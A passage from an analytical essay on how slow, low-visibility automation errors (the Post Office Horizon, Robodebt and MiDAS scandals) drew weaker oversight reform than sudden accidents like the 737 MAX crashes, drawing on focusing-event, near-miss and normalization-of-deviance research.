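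On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had again acted on false data from one sensor. Preliminary findings indicated that the crew knew the procedure and switched off the electric trim as instructed, but could not correct the trim by hand at the speed they were flying, and later turned the electric trim back on.

Chinese and European regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, 20 months after the second crash. By then MCAS compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly in response to one event. Every MAX pilot also had to complete simulator training. Boeing had originally persuaded regulators that pilots who already flew the previous 737 did not need it. In December 2020 Congress passed a law tightening aircraft certification, including how it treats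 assumptions about pilots' responses.

Both crashes were sudden and public, and the first killed more people. The second made it much harder to treat the first as an isolated case of poor maintenance and crew error at one airline. Public attention to an accident may therefore not lead to a redesign if decision makers still think a smaller response is enough.

### Why repairs were often quicker

The table measures each interval from the accident named.

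| Accident | Change to equipment | Change to training |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Staff call for direct valve indication: about 4 months | Simulator and requalification rule: 8 years; wider training rule: 14 years |
| Colgan Air 3407 | The stall warning had worked | Law: 18 months; final rule: almost 5 years; last major exercises: 10 years |
| Air France 447 | Order to replace probes: 3 months | European airlines' new recovery training: about 7 years |
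| Lion Air 610 | Software revision unfinished at the second crash | New manual text: 9 days; no simulator requirement |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Revised software approved: 20 months | Simulator training required: 20 months |

These dates make some of the delays look longer than they were, because the NRC changed examinations and staffing before it had a final rule, and airlines could adopt new training early. The dates also mark different stages, from recommendation to compliance. Even so, agreeing to replace a defective probe was easier than agreeing on what every pilot should practise, who should pay for it and how examiners should judge the result.

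The MAX is the only case in the table where the equipment and training changes took effect together. Boeing could not deliver the aircraft, and airlines could not earn money from it, until both were ready. After the other accidents, reactors kept running and aircraft kept flying while regulators debated the changes. This difference in incentives probably explains some of the difference in speed, although five accidents are too few to separate its effect from other causes.

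The number of lives the training saved is harder to estimate. After the Colgan crash in 2009, no US passenger airline had another accident that killed dozens of people until a mid-air collision near Washington in January 2025. But aircraft, maintenance and air traffic control also changed over those years, and such crashes were already rare enough before 2009 that long gaps could occur by chance.

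### Evidence from ordinary flights

Aviation regulators also responded to trends across many flights. In January 2013, six months before the Asiana accident, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety notice to airlines, reported an increase in manual handling errors. The evidence came from data on normal flights as well as incidents and accidents. AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* quotes the agency's concern that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly.

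The notice encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and everyday operations. The NBAA (2013), a business aviation association, summarised the advice as turning off the autopilot when the workload is low, including during cruise in some airspace. The European regulator, EASA (2013), issued a similar bulletin that cited the American notice, and a revised version says that continuous use of automation does not help pilots maintain their manual skills. These warnings drew on a gradual increase in recorded errors that passengers would hardly have noticed. The increase does not prove that automation caused the errors, since better recording alone can produce one.

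Later in 2013, a group of government and industry specialists recommended that pilots have opportunities to practise manual flight, according to Gan and Gan. Two bodies had convened the group, one that advised the FAA on rules and another that coordinated airline safety work. The group's recommendation and the FAA's notice both encouraged practice but did not require airlines to provide any particular amount.

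In 2016 the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, examined what had followed. Gan and Gan report that the Inspector General found the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The FAA was also not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, so three years after identifying a plausible cause of declining skill and recommending more practice, it could not tell whether pilots were getting that practice.

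The FAA has since given airlines more detailed advice. In one notice, it asked them to include the notice's content in their operating policies and ground training, and to reinforce it in flight training and proficiency checks. The notice listed the simulator study by Casner and colleagues among its related guidance. In November 2022 the agency issued a longer advisory circular on managing an aircraft's flight path, which covers manual flying and monitoring automation. These documents can change what airlines teach, but they are guidance and do not require anyone to count hours of manual flight.

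### What practice minimums establish

Two older kinds of rule set a minimum amount of recent work. A US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the preceding 90 days, according to the 2026 regulations cited by Gan and Gan. A US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, under *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming.

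The counts are easy to verify and make it hard for someone to return from a long absence without any recent experience. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual precision approach better than total flying experience. This is some evidence for requiring recent practice, but it does not show that three landings are enough to keep a pilot competent or that 56 hours a quarter are enough for a reactor operator.

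The minimum for pilots counts only takeoffs and landings. A pilot who flies by hand for two minutes after each takeoff and two minutes before each landing would meet it with three flights, or 12 minutes of manual flying, in 90 days. Those minutes need not involve high altitude, unreliable instruments or working out a position without a map. A pilot could meet the minimum every quarter and never practise the situation that the crew of Air France 447 could not handle, so airlines depend on simulators for that practice. The European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years, according to Ong and colleagues, but completing those hours does not show what a pilot can do unless someone examines it by the end.

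Reactor operators must spend much more time at work, 56 or 60 hours in a quarter, but the rule does not specify what must happen in that time. The NRC defines active performance as holding a position on the shift crew that requires a licence, so an uneventful night counts as much as a difficult start-up. Regulatory staff worried about this weakness in the late 1960s.

An extreme case came to light days after the NRC published its 1987 rule. On 31 March, the agency shut down a reactor at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, after discovering that operators and supervisors regularly slept on duty. Its investigation found that the misconduct had gone on for at least five months and also included video games and rubber-band fights. The operators had been present for their shifts, so attendance records would have looked satisfactory.

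A pilot's minimum applies to the preceding 90 days, while an operator's quota restarts each quarter. As worded, the nuclear rule appears to allow an operator to work five 12-hour shifts at the start of January and five more at the end of June, more than five months apart. Few plants would presumably schedule anyone that way, but the quota is still better at ensuring a minimum amount of work each quarter than at preventing long absences.

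Tests provide some of the information that the counts leave out. US reactor operators must pass an annual operating test, and their requalification includes yearly practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. A good test can show whether a crew recognises a leak or recovers from a stall, at least in the scenarios it includes, but a poor one can give false reassurance, as the scores at Three Mile Island did. Examiners can learn little about how quickly a skill will fade before the next test unless they compare several results over time.

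The United States now has a more flexible approach for some new reactors. On 25 March 2026 the NRC announced a licensing framework for any type of reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires the owner of a plant licensed this way to design a programme in which operators work as often as they need to stay proficient, rather than a fixed number of shifts. The programme must include steps for restoring proficiency after a lapse, and the NRC must approve it. Operators must also pass a complete examination at least every 24 months, and anyone who fails must stop licensed work until they have retrained and passed.

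A proficiency programme could produce better practice than a shift count, because a plant that runs quietly for years could require its operators to spend more time on simulated failures. It is also harder for an outsider to check than a count of seven shifts, because judging it requires evidence of how fast the relevant skills fade at a kind of plant that may have little operating history.

The rules for existing reactors may change too. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing*, a February 2026 presentation, listed the regulations on operators' licences among those under revision. On 1 July the agency proposed broad changes to licensing and oversight, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove ["rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism"](S21). The shift minimum was still in force in mid-July.

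## Automated decisions that stayed wrong for years

Three public bodies accused people of owing money on the basis of faulty automated systems: the Post Office in the UK, the Department of Human Services in Australia and the unemployment agency in Michigan. Michigan's system did this for almost two years, Australia's for more than four and the British one for well over a decade. A plane crash is an obvious failure and brings investigators within hours, but a letter telling one person that they owe money attracts far less attention, even when thousands of others have received the same letter. The people accused could see the sum demanded, but they could not see anyone else's case and usually had no way to trace the sum to a fault.

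### How Horizon turned software faults into debts

Most British post offices are run by sub-postmasters, who are usually self-employed and work under contract. Between about September 1999 and early 2002 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a subsidiary of the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, in all its branches. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. At the end of an accounting period the sub-postmaster counted what was there:

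shortfall = holdings according to Horizon − holdings counted in the branch

Theft reduces the second figure. A software fault can increase the first, and the shortfall looks the same either way.

One of the two main court judgments of 2019 describes such a fault at Dalmellington, in Scotland. In October 2015 a member of staff recorded £8,000 in cash arriving at an outreach branch. The screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The branch then appeared to be missing £24,000 that had never existed. Fujitsu looked for similar duplications and found 112 over five years, most of them already corrected individually.

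The Post Office treated shortfalls as real losses for which sub-postmasters were liable under their contracts. From 2005 they also had no way to record a dispute in Horizon when closing an accounting period. To start the next period properly, they had to make up the difference or accept it as a debt to settle centrally. Some entered false cash figures to keep the branch open, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Many who rang the helpline recalled being told that nobody else had the problem.

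From 2000 until the autumn of 2013, the Post Office itself also prosecuted people in England and Wales, using Horizon data as evidence that money had gone missing. Other authorities brought cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. According to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, about 1,000 people across the UK were wrongly prosecuted. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, estimates that around 7.5 percent of those prosecuted were acquitted.

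Convictions then made it harder to question the software. In 2010, a jury wrongly convicted the sub-postmaster Seema Misra on the basis of Horizon data. A Post Office lawyer afterwards wrote that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon.

### Who knew about the faults

The inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show false gains and losses. It also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known this about the first version, and that employees of both organisations knew it about the version that replaced it in 2010. Many witnesses were very reluctant to accept that the Post Office had known. Williams is leaving the supporting evidence for later volumes, so readers can't yet check who knew about which fault and when.

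Sub-postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived. In 2009 they formed a campaign group, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, and members of Parliament took up their cases. In July 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert who had testified for it had known of bugs and failed to disclose them. The Post Office stopped prosecuting sub-postmasters soon afterwards but continued to defend the system in public.

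Fujitsu had records of known errors and could see when the same fault affected several branches. Its staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office long denied. A sub-postmaster trying to explain a discrepancy in the accounts had only the till and some receipts.

### What the judgment, the drama and the legislation changed

About 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled on their contracts and rejected the Post Office's position that sub-postmasters were liable for any shortfall they could not explain. In December he found that bugs in the Horizon software had caused false shortfalls and that its first version was "not remotely robust". The Barrister's *Evidence from computers* argues that the truth emerged only because the group action had massive financial resources behind it. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained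 fiction' on faulty Horizon system* puts the settlement at £58 million, most of which went on legal fees.

The judgments gave the claimants an authoritative account of the faults, but a civil court could not quash criminal convictions. Appeal courts began quashing them case by case in 2020 and had overturned fewer than 100 by the start of 2024.

In January 2024 ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about the campaign led by former sub-postmaster Alan Bates. City AM reports that more than 10 million people watched it in the first week of the month. The judge had established most of what it showed four years earlier, but the drama made many more people aware and angry. Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report* credits that outrage with leading to legislation. In May 2024 Parliament quashed the qualifying convictions in England, Wales and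 Northern Ireland all at once, without anyone having to appeal, and Scotland passed a similar act.

The legislation therefore changed the legal status of people already convicted but did not establish who was responsible, which the inquiry and the police are still investigating. In July 2026 Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said that he would publish the remaining five volumes of his report together and was "still some months away" from finishing. He had not published them by the end of November, when Rowe reported that police were focusing on 15 suspects and preparing files for prosecutors.

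### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to prove that the computer had been working properly. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that this became difficult as the volume of computer evidence grew. After section 69 was repealed, courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

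Prosecutors still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But once a court accepted that the money was missing, the defendant had to supply another explanation, and the presumption meant that the defence had to cast doubt on Horizon. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) observes that the party challenging computer evidence is often the one least familiar with the technology. Sub-postmasters needed evidence of bugs to challenge the system, and most of it belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office.

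Bringing back section 69 might not have been enough to protect subpostmasters. Courts had accepted that someone familiar with a computer's normal operation could vouch for it without being an expert, so a Post Office or Fujitsu employee could presumably have done so for Horizon. A duty to disclose error logs, software changes and similar complaints from other branches would have been more useful, because it would have supplied evidence that one branch could not collect.

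In January 2025 the UK government's consultation *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* invited evidence on whether to change the presumption. Probable Futures, an academic research group, proposed shifting the burden onto prosecutors and software developers. The consultation has closed, and the government does not appear to have changed the presumption.

### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

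Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held figures for longer periods, often a whole year. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the scheme divided yearly income by 26, compared the result with what the person had reported, and automatically raised a debt if the figures differed.

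Suppose that, under simplified rules, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150. A woman works for the first half of the tax year, earning $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and claims no benefit. She then studies for the other 13 fortnights, earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives $6,500 in benefits. The tax office records her income for the year as $26,000.

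Averaged income: 26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

Supposed entitlement: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $75 a fortnight

Supposed overpayment: 13 × (500 − 75) = $5,525

She owes nothing, but averaging has assigned half her wages to months when she had none. If she had earned a steady $1,000 every fortnight and reported it, the calculation would have found no discrepancy. The method works for people with stable earnings, which many people on benefits do not have. Peter Whiteford, an expert who prepared a report for the later royal commission, noted in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to be misjudged because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

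Before Robodebt, the department had compared tax and benefit records and sometimes averaged income, but its officers treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask the recipient or an employer for payslips. Robodebt removed most of this human checking. Recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, and if they did not, the department filled the gap by averaging their income. The number of discrepancy letters rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. They covered benefits going back to 2010, so recipients might need payslips they no longer had from a job they had left five years earlier.

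### Why the warnings did not stop Robodebt

Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that raising debts in this way did not comply with social security law. The proposal still went to cabinet with an assurance that it needed no new legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the government draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft.

Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* cites several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions. An appeal would have brought the question before a body whose rulings were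 public, but the department did not appeal. Each decision helped the person who had complained, and the department kept using the same method on everyone else.

When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it to zero, leaving the court with little to decide. Legal aid lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken. By September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had formally advised it that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and eight days later it conceded Amato's case. The court declared the demand for payment invalid.

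The New Daily (2023) reports that the robodebt scheme wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and that victims and the government reached a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. These figures are larger because many people never paid the debts raised against them.

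The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme began in August 2022, almost three years after the averaging stopped, so it had no part in stopping the scheme. It reported in July 2023 and concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission had far more power than any recipient to reconstruct what had happened. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), it heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government. It could explain how officials had ignored or suppressed the warnings.

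### MiDAS and the fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared claims with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two didn't match. Failure to reply could lead to an automatic finding of fraud, and some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. State law set the penalty at up to four times the overpayment, so a $1,000 error could become a $5,000 debt before interest.

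According to Government Technology, MiDAS made these findings without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, on claims dating back as far as 2007. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 53,633 cases were flagged and that a first state review found 93 percent of the cases it examined were wrong. The 93 percent covers only [determinations made by the computer](S24) among the cases reviewed by then.

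The completed review reached a lower but still very high figure. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers fraud cases against 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one:

| How the original finding was made | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

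These figures imply about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent of the 62,784 cases reviewed. In most of them, the claimant had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85 percent is therefore the error rate for fraud accusations, and the share of people who owed nothing was smaller.

The investigators' figure suggests that adding a person does not necessarily solve the problem. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the reversals in a batch of cases that, according to Government Technology, had involved some human work. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and was then laid off for eight would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, making an honest claim look false.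 An investigator who applied the same rule would reach the same wrong answer, just as the officers of the Royal Majesty confirmed their position by copying it from the faulty GPS.

Appeals had contained evidence of the problem. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found fraud affirmed in only 8 percent of appeals. This was reason enough to examine a random sample of the cases that were not appealed, though it did not establish a 92 percent error rate, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. According to the later review, appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, compared with 62,784 in which the person never appealed.

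The agency stopped the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left the decisions to trained staff. A federal lawsuit had begun that April, when the backlog of all unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000, as FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports. The auditor's reports came out in 2016, too late to have prompted the decision, but they documented the errors and the poor notices. After the first review, Congressman Sander Levin called on the state to examine every case.

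### Who could see the pattern and who could stop it

| | Horizon | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held records of many cases | Fujitsu and the Post Office | Department of Human Services | State unemployment agency |
| What the accused had to show | A fault in software they could not inspect | What they had earned each fortnight, years earlier | That a discrepancy was not fraud, sometimes after a notice they never saw |
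| Who could stop it | The Post Office | The department and ministers | The agency |
| What forced action | Group lawsuit, then public anger after a drama | Test cases and the resulting legal advice | Probably a lawsuit, appeals and political pressure |

In all three cases, the organisation that could stop the system also held the best evidence against it and had a financial reason to keep using it. The Post Office recovered money from sub-postmasters, Robodebt was a budget measure, and Michigan collected large penalties. Anyone who raised a doubt was therefore proposing that the organisation give up money as well as repair a system, though these incentives do not show that everyone involved acted dishonestly.

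Placing the burden of proof on the accused also made the organisations' information less reliable. Some people paid a false debt because they could not disprove it or afford to contest it. Anyone who counted payments as admissions would have become more confident in the system as it produced more false debts. If the organisations had been required to prove each debt, they would have discovered much sooner how often they lacked proof.

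### Blaming the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may hold someone responsible for an automated system's failure even though that person had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

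Sub-postmasters fit this description closely. They operated the terminals, signed the accounts and were responsible for the cash, but could not see or correct the code. By blaming them, the Post Office avoided questioning every other branch's figures.

The idea fits Robodebt and MiDAS less well, because benefit claimants did not operate either system. They were nearest to the error only because the debts were in their names. The organisations still gave them part of an overseer's job when they expected them to find the mistake and produce the evidence, without the records or authority an overseer would need.

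Elish's cases are high-profile accidents, including Three Mile Island and Air France 447, in which everyone knew that something had failed before they argued about whom to blame. In the Horizon case, the blame came first, and once a shortfall had been attributed to theft, there appeared to be no software failure to investigate.

### Paying people back and changing the oversight

Britain's largest response has been compensation. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The Post Office has apologised unreservedly. All 19 recommendations in the inquiry's first volume concern redress, restorative justice or the timetable for responding. One would create a permanent public body to run compensation schemes,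 which could help victims of a future failure sooner but would not help detect the failure.

The Post Office no longer brings these prosecutions, and sub-postmasters can now register a dispute through Horizon. But the assumption that the software was accurate persisted after it was replaced in 2010, and Williams has warned that the version introduced in 2017 may be less robust than he first supposed. His remaining volumes may include more recommendations on oversight.

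Australia stopped raising debts from averages alone, which removed the main source of error. The Conversation's *Department of Human Services* reports that the department at one stage planned to keep averaging as one part of the process and add what it called "proof points". The royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body with power to monitor and audit them. The government accepted most of the recommendations, at least in principle, but how much changes depends on whether such a body can obtain a department's records and halt a scheme.

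Michigan made the clearest early change to oversight. Besides agreeing to refund more than $20.8 million, it returned fraud decisions to staff, stopped treating quarterly averages as proof, created an investigations division and began rewriting its letters. State law now forbids a fraud finding based solely on a discrepancy that a computer found. In December 2023, eight years after the human checks returned, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still listed the old software as due for replacement.

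## Does slowness itself reduce the pressure to redesign oversight?

Within a year of the accident at Three Mile Island, regulators had begun to change who stood watch in American reactor control rooms. British sub-postmasters complained about Horizon almost as soon as it arrived, and nearly twenty years passed before a court found that its bugs had caused false shortfalls. One explanation is that people in authority respond to the kind of harm a reactor accident threatens and overlook the kind that false debts do. The argument can be set out in steps:

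1. Oversight changes lastingly only if someone with authority over it pays attention to the failure.
2. People with that authority attend mainly to harm that is concentrated and that they can trace to the automation.
3. The harm from slow, low-visibility errors is usually neither concentrated nor easy to trace.
4. While such an error continues, overseers may become worse at finding it.
5. So, for the same total harm, slow, low-visibility errors lead to less redesign of oversight than sudden, visible ones.

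The first premise is nearly true by definition, since somebody has to order and pay for new training or staffing. But the attention doesn't have to be public. In 1973 American regulators began requiring reactor operators to requalify after the regulators' own staff noticed that operators were getting less practice. Most research on attention concerns legislatures and newspapers, so it is a weaker guide to how a hospital manager responds to a monthly table of errors.

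### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. He thought officials often needed such a push before they would act on indicators, such as accident statistics, or on feedback from existing programmes. Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, restates his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls on one area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

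A focusing event, such as a major oil spill, gives people who already have a solution a brief chance to attach it to a problem everyone is discussing. Their opponents try to delay the debate until alarm fades and the costs become clear. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of these events changed the dominant issues in their field. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

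A slow, low-visibility error lacks almost everything in the definition. But Birkland calls the events "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention one will attract until afterwards, which makes the theory hard to refute. The theory is also better at explaining what officials discuss than what they change. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a 2019 conference draft, Birkland called his original theory "rather mechanistic" and "at best incomplete". He now says an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but doesn't guarantee change. The Colgan crash fits this description, since the FAA had proposed its new training rule a month before it.

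DeLeo and colleagues tested whether disease outbreaks draw attention by comparing case numbers for several diseases with mentions in the New York Times and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020. Only SARS and COVID-19 had a statistically significant effect on mentions in both. SARS behaved like a typical focusing event, with a sharp rise in cases that was mostly over within months. The swine flu of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 also escalated quickly, but neither had a significant effect on both measures. COVID-19 dominated the agendas of both the newspaper and Congress, although the researchers describe it as slow in onset and expected by experts. Suddenness therefore predicts attention only loosely, and a very harmful event can apparently draw attention without it.

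### Learning from lucky outcomes

Near misses help show whether people respond to danger or only to harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped avert failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly worse after a failure.

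In a second set of experiments, people with information about near misses made riskier choices than people without it. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

Some extra confidence after a safe outcome is reasonable, but not much. Suppose an engineer thinks that a launch has either a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, and considers the two equally likely. The average risk is 5.5 percent. After one safe launch, the probability that the lower figure is correct becomes:

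0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52

The average risk falls only to about 5.3 percent. If a piece of the rocket came loose during that launch, the engineer has good reason to raise the estimate instead.

A slow error also looks like a success until someone notices its harm. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen extend the term "near miss" to small failures in everyday business that cause no immediate harm and often pass without comment. Many slow errors fit that description. However, the participants in the 2008 experiments knew what had happened, whereas an overseer may not know that an error has occurred.

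People's response to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used situations including a hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People underestimated later danger when they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Managers may be able to influence this interpretation. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. Staff recognised more near misses when NASA's leaders stressed the project's importance and emphasised safety more relative to other goals. This is some evidence that people can learn to notice danger before it does harm, though records of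 past missions can't show that the leaders' emphasis caused the difference.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied actual failures in the space industry. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that they examined more than 4,600 orbital launches across nine countries from 1957 to 2004, a period with 426 failures. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome, to relate each launch's result to the organisation's earlier successes and failures. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later than those that had not.

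The researchers also estimated how quickly the lessons faded. Organisations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures after one year, compared with 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If the same rates applied every year, they would retain the following after five years:

From failures: 0.89⁵ ≈ 56 percent

From successes: 0.34⁵ ≈ 0.5 percent

These percentages come from a term in a statistical model, and nobody tested what the engineers remembered. The magnitude of a failure also affected how well organisations learned, according to Madsen and Desai's abstract.

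Desai compared two shuttle flights to illustrate the result. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes how insulation broke off Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission continued, and NASA did little to follow up. The next year, insulation broke off Columbia, and the shuttle was destroyed and its crew of seven died. The investigation that followed recommended 29 changes.

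Launch failures are hard to hide, so the study compares visible failures with successes and has no group of hidden failures. It is relevant to slow errors only because an organisation that misses a failure will record it as a success, and will presumably learn as little from it as from a real success. The study also measured the outcomes of later launches, which engineers could have improved by changing the rocket without changing human oversight. Organisations that gave up after a failure would also have dropped out of the data, which could make those that continued appear to have learned more than they did.

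### Getting used to a problem

In 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its boosters. People at NASA had noticed O-ring problems many times before. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had tried to solve them with measures such as heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the case, called this process "the normalization of deviance", in which departures from an organisation's norms become part of how it works.

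In her account, engineers found a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially and reviewed the evidence. Officials then accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each time, the reviewers compared the damage with what they had accepted before, so their standard loosened gradually without anyone deciding that it should. The evidence was also confusing. Damage could decrease from one flight to the next, which suggested that the latest fix had worked, and recurring damage began to look normal.

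A manager can make the same mistake with a table of results. If a system's accuracy falls by a third of a percentage point each month, a manager who investigates only monthly falls of more than half a point will never investigate, even though accuracy will be 8 points lower after two years. A manager who applied the same half-point threshold to the total fall since the first result would investigate in the second month.

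At NASA, people with authority did pay attention to the problem, and it remained. Gradual change can therefore reduce the pressure for reform in a way the argument's first two premises leave out. Vaughan's account doesn't show how often this happens, because she reconstructed it from a single programme that had already ended in disaster.

### Creeping crises

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, use the term "creeping crisis" for a threat to a society's values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and in different places. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities do too little about it. Unlike a conventional crisis, it begins and ends slowly.

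Two of their examples support the idea that concentrated harm attracts attention. Many people in the United States were dying of AIDS in the 1980s, but the Reagan administration began to treat the epidemic as a health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Experts in the Netherlands had warned about organised crime for years before Derk Wiersum, a lawyer representing a witness against a gang leader, was murdered in September 2019. Politicians called for a coordinated response the next day.

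The definition of a creeping crisis includes an inadequate response, so a slow threat that officials handled well would not count as one. A collection of creeping crises therefore cannot show that officials usually handle slow threats badly. Many of these crises are also publicly known. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard's *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* describes problems that persist despite periodic public attention, whereas an automation error may persist because nobody knows about it.

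Boin and colleagues also explain how a partial response can help a threat persist. When officials deal with a symptom, people may stop paying attention to its cause. This could have happened each time the Australian government cancelled one person's debt under Robodebt but kept using the same method.

Slowness may also make officials reluctant to admit a problem. After a sudden event, they can say that nobody could have foreseen it, which DeLeo and colleagues say shifts the blame from human failings to chance. Boin and colleagues observe that a long build-up makes this defence difficult. An official who admits a ten-year-old error also admits ten years of inaction, and the admission becomes more embarrassing with each year of delay. The Post Office's long defence of Horizon fits this pattern, though the Post Office also had money to lose.

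### One hundred deaths in a day or over five years

Real cases differ in too many ways to show which property of the harm matters most, but a thought experiment can vary one property at a time. Suppose software recommends drug doses in 50 hospitals. In one version, a faulty update kills 100 patients at a single hospital in a day, and everyone soon knows why. In the other, slightly wrong doses cause 100 extra deaths over five years among 10,000 seriously ill patients, of whom 1,000 would have died anyway.

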